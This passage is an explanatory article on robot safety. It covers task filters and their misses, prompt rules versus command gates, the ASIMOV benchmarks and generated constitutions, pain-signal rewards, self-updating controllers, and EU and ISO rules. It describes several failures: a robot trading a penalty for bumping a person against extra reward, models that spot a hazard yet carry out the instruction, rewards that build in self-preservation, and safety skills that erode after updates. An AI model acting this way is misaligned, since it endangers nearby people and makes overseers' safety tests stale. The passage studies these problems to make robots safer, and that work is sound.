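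The filter missed 14 unsuitable tasks, all meant for remote control, and the human operators caught and refused them. The prompt for remote-control tasks had asked for complex and creative movements to keep the data varied, so the filter was weakest where the proposals were most inventive.

A harder test used five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. The table gives the results of a filter that contained the rules:

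| Prompt that produced the tasks | Acceptable before filtering | Acceptable after filtering | Unsuitable tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for dangerous tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 | 34 of 36 |
| Contained no rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 | 35 of 41 |
| Contained the rules | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 15 |

The paper prints the last entry as 26 of 39, but the other figures in the row imply 10 of 15. Putting the rules in the first prompt raised the share of acceptable tasks from 18 to 70 per cent. The filter then caught a smaller share of the remaining unsuitable tasks, probably because they were less obvious than the ones produced on request, such as poking a person with a pen. Even with the rules in both places, one in six of the accepted tasks was unsuitable.

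Ahn and colleagues used other safeguards alongside the rules. The robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and each had an emergency stop button. One person watched three to five moving robots, or up to eight stationary ones, and had to keep them in sight unless a barrier closed off the area. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand, so the 77,000 attempts are weak evidence of how the rules would work in a kitchen where people leave knives out.

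The robots didn't learn while they worked, so people could have examined the recordings before any robot learned from them. Ahn and colleagues later used the recordings to retrain another controller, RT-1, whose success at wiping rose from one to three out of ten trials.

### Rules in a prompt and rules that can stop the arm

A language model can issue the wrong command even when its prompt contains the right rule. *Physical Agentic AI*, an August 2026 paper on directing a team of robots, tested this with eight deliberately introduced faults. Planners that had the relevant knowledge only in their prompts blocked none of them. A separate gate that could refuse to pass on a command blocked all eight without blocking any valid commands. Because the test had only eight cases, the gate's true success rate could be as low as 68 per cent.

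How a system checks for danger may also matter. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), the robot gets household instructions that would put a harmful object where a child or pet will find it, such as in the kids' bowl or the cat's platter. The ordinary control loop prompts the model to work towards the user's goal and give up only if the goal can't be achieved. The alternative asks the model a yes-or-no safety question before the arm moves, and the robot doesn't act if the answer is "no". As the title indicates, a model can recognise a hazard when asked about it and still carry out the instruction when its job is to act.

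### Rules generated from imagined accidents

Three rules about living, sharp and electrical things leave out many hazards. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, produced longer lists of rules automatically, starting from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. One model suggested a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited it into the picture. A model then wrote instructions that would be safe or unsafe in that scene, and a rule to prevent the unsafe ones. To improve a rule, a language model generated a situation in which the rule would fail, then amended the rule.

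They also published the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains questions based on such pictures, on injury reports from American hospitals and on ethical dilemmas. The score is the share of instructions that a model classifies as people do, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. These are results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Told to treat good as bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
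| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3 per cent in the abstract is an average that includes the deliberately corrupted model. In normal use, the best constitution added only 4.1 points. Its main benefit was that a model told to reverse its values still applied the written rules fairly well. Even that comparison favours the constitutions, because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable. Amendments improved many generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws less effective.

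Sermanet and colleagues value written rules because people can read and change them. But the best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so few people would check all of it. A version with 12,545 characters scored 82.3 per cent and seems a better compromise. Applying rules also takes common sense. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one rule protected fragile items.

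### What the newer ASIMOV tests measure

Judging an instruction is easier than supervising a robot while it moves. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added questions about physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and videos in which a model has to recognise when to intervene.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests a model that directs a vision-language-action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the directing model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, stop the robot after a hardware fault or when a person is too close, avoid assigning tasks that the other model probably can't do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear.

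Hansen and Xu (2026) report Google DeepMind's own tests of its new directing model in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. In these tests, the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also halted a humanoid when someone was close and let it resume only once the area was clear. On a different task, finding the moment in a video when something happens, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 cm in that time, so a robot would still need a faster safeguard. Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

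*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that existing tests of timely intervention use simulation or video, and none measures the whole delay on a physical robot. Newer benchmarks, such as RoboRisk from *LEASH* (2026), separate instructions a robot should refuse from unexpected events during a task. RoboRisk counts carrying a knife over someone's hand as harm, even if nobody gets cut.

### Pain signals protect the robot

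Schmidhuber builds a safeguard into the reward through the pain sensors discussed in the previous section. He explains that once the robot's world model can predict a collision, the robot can choose another path without having to crash first. Unlike a list of rules, this can work for tasks that nobody anticipated.

Pain signals may not keep a robot from hurting people, because its sensors measure damage to the robot. Hitting a steel shelf would cause a strong pain signal, knocking over a toddler might cause a weak one, and spilling hot tea on someone would cause none. Designers could add a penalty for hurting people, but the robot would need some way to detect injuries, including burns, which a force sensor can't detect.

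A robot that maximises its total reward can also accept a penalty to earn more elsewhere. Suppose it loses 5 points for bumping into a person and gains 1 for each cup it puts on the shelf. If a shortcut past someone's elbow causes one bump but leaves time for ten more cups, the robot gains 5 points overall. AutoRT's force limit, by contrast, pauses the arm regardless of how many cups are left. Rewarding a robot for keeping its battery charged and its body intact also builds in the self-preservation that Bengio and colleagues worry about.

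### A safety test covers the controller that was tested

All these checks become less reliable if the robot keeps learning after delivery. In their 2026 survey of humanoids that improve themselves, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two loops. In the fast one, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts and its controller stays fixed. In the slow one, which takes hours to months, its experience changes the system:

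s_{τ+1} = E(s_τ, e_τ, θ_τ)

Here s_τ is the whole system after update number τ, including its controller, perception, memory, planning and model of its own body. In the same notation, e_τ is the robot's recent experience, E is the procedure that updates the system, and θ_τ contains that procedure's settings, which can also change. A safety test of s_τ doesn't cover s_{τ+1}, the system after the next update.

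Suppose a robot arm passes a test in June because it stops whenever a hand comes within 30 cm. For the next month it practises putting cups away at night, when the kitchen is empty, and updates to its controller make it faster. None of the new recordings contains a hand, so the training does nothing to preserve the arm's reaction to one. By July it stops only when a hand is within 5 cm. The June result was accurate for the old controller but doesn't apply to the updated one, and a July test that only counted cups would show an improvement.

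Nguyen and colleagues propose that a robot should adopt an update only if the new system stays within an approved region. A world model would check this under human oversight. They argue that existing systems don't explicitly prevent an update from weakening a safety-critical ability, and that current safeguards largely ignore changes to the robot's body. They also want evaluators to track how often safety gets worse over a robot's lifetime.

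PlayWorld exposed a weakness in using a world model as the checker. A model trained mostly on successes can predict a successful grasp where the real gripper misses. Similarly, if the world model in the kitchen example learned only from nights without people, it might not predict the danger to a hand. Repeating the original safety test after every update would be slower but more dependable. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers increasingly put updates in small add-on modules, which are easier to remove if a test fails. RATS, by comparison, marks a new function as verified once it works often enough, without testing whether it is safe.

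### What European law and the ISO standards require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for machine learning with what it calls self-evolving behaviour. If a machine uses this kind of learning for a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm, the manufacturer can't certify that function without an assessment by an independent body. A network that only decides which cup to stack doesn't trigger this requirement by itself.

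The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that can be foreseen from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A fence or a map can easily define the movement space, but defining the tasks is much harder when the robot is meant to invent them. The manufacturer may have to specify what is forbidden as well as what is allowed. These rules were adopted in 2023 and may have been amended since.

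In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. Humanoids need additional rules because they have to balance. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone nearby. In 2025, ISO was also developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep themselves upright.
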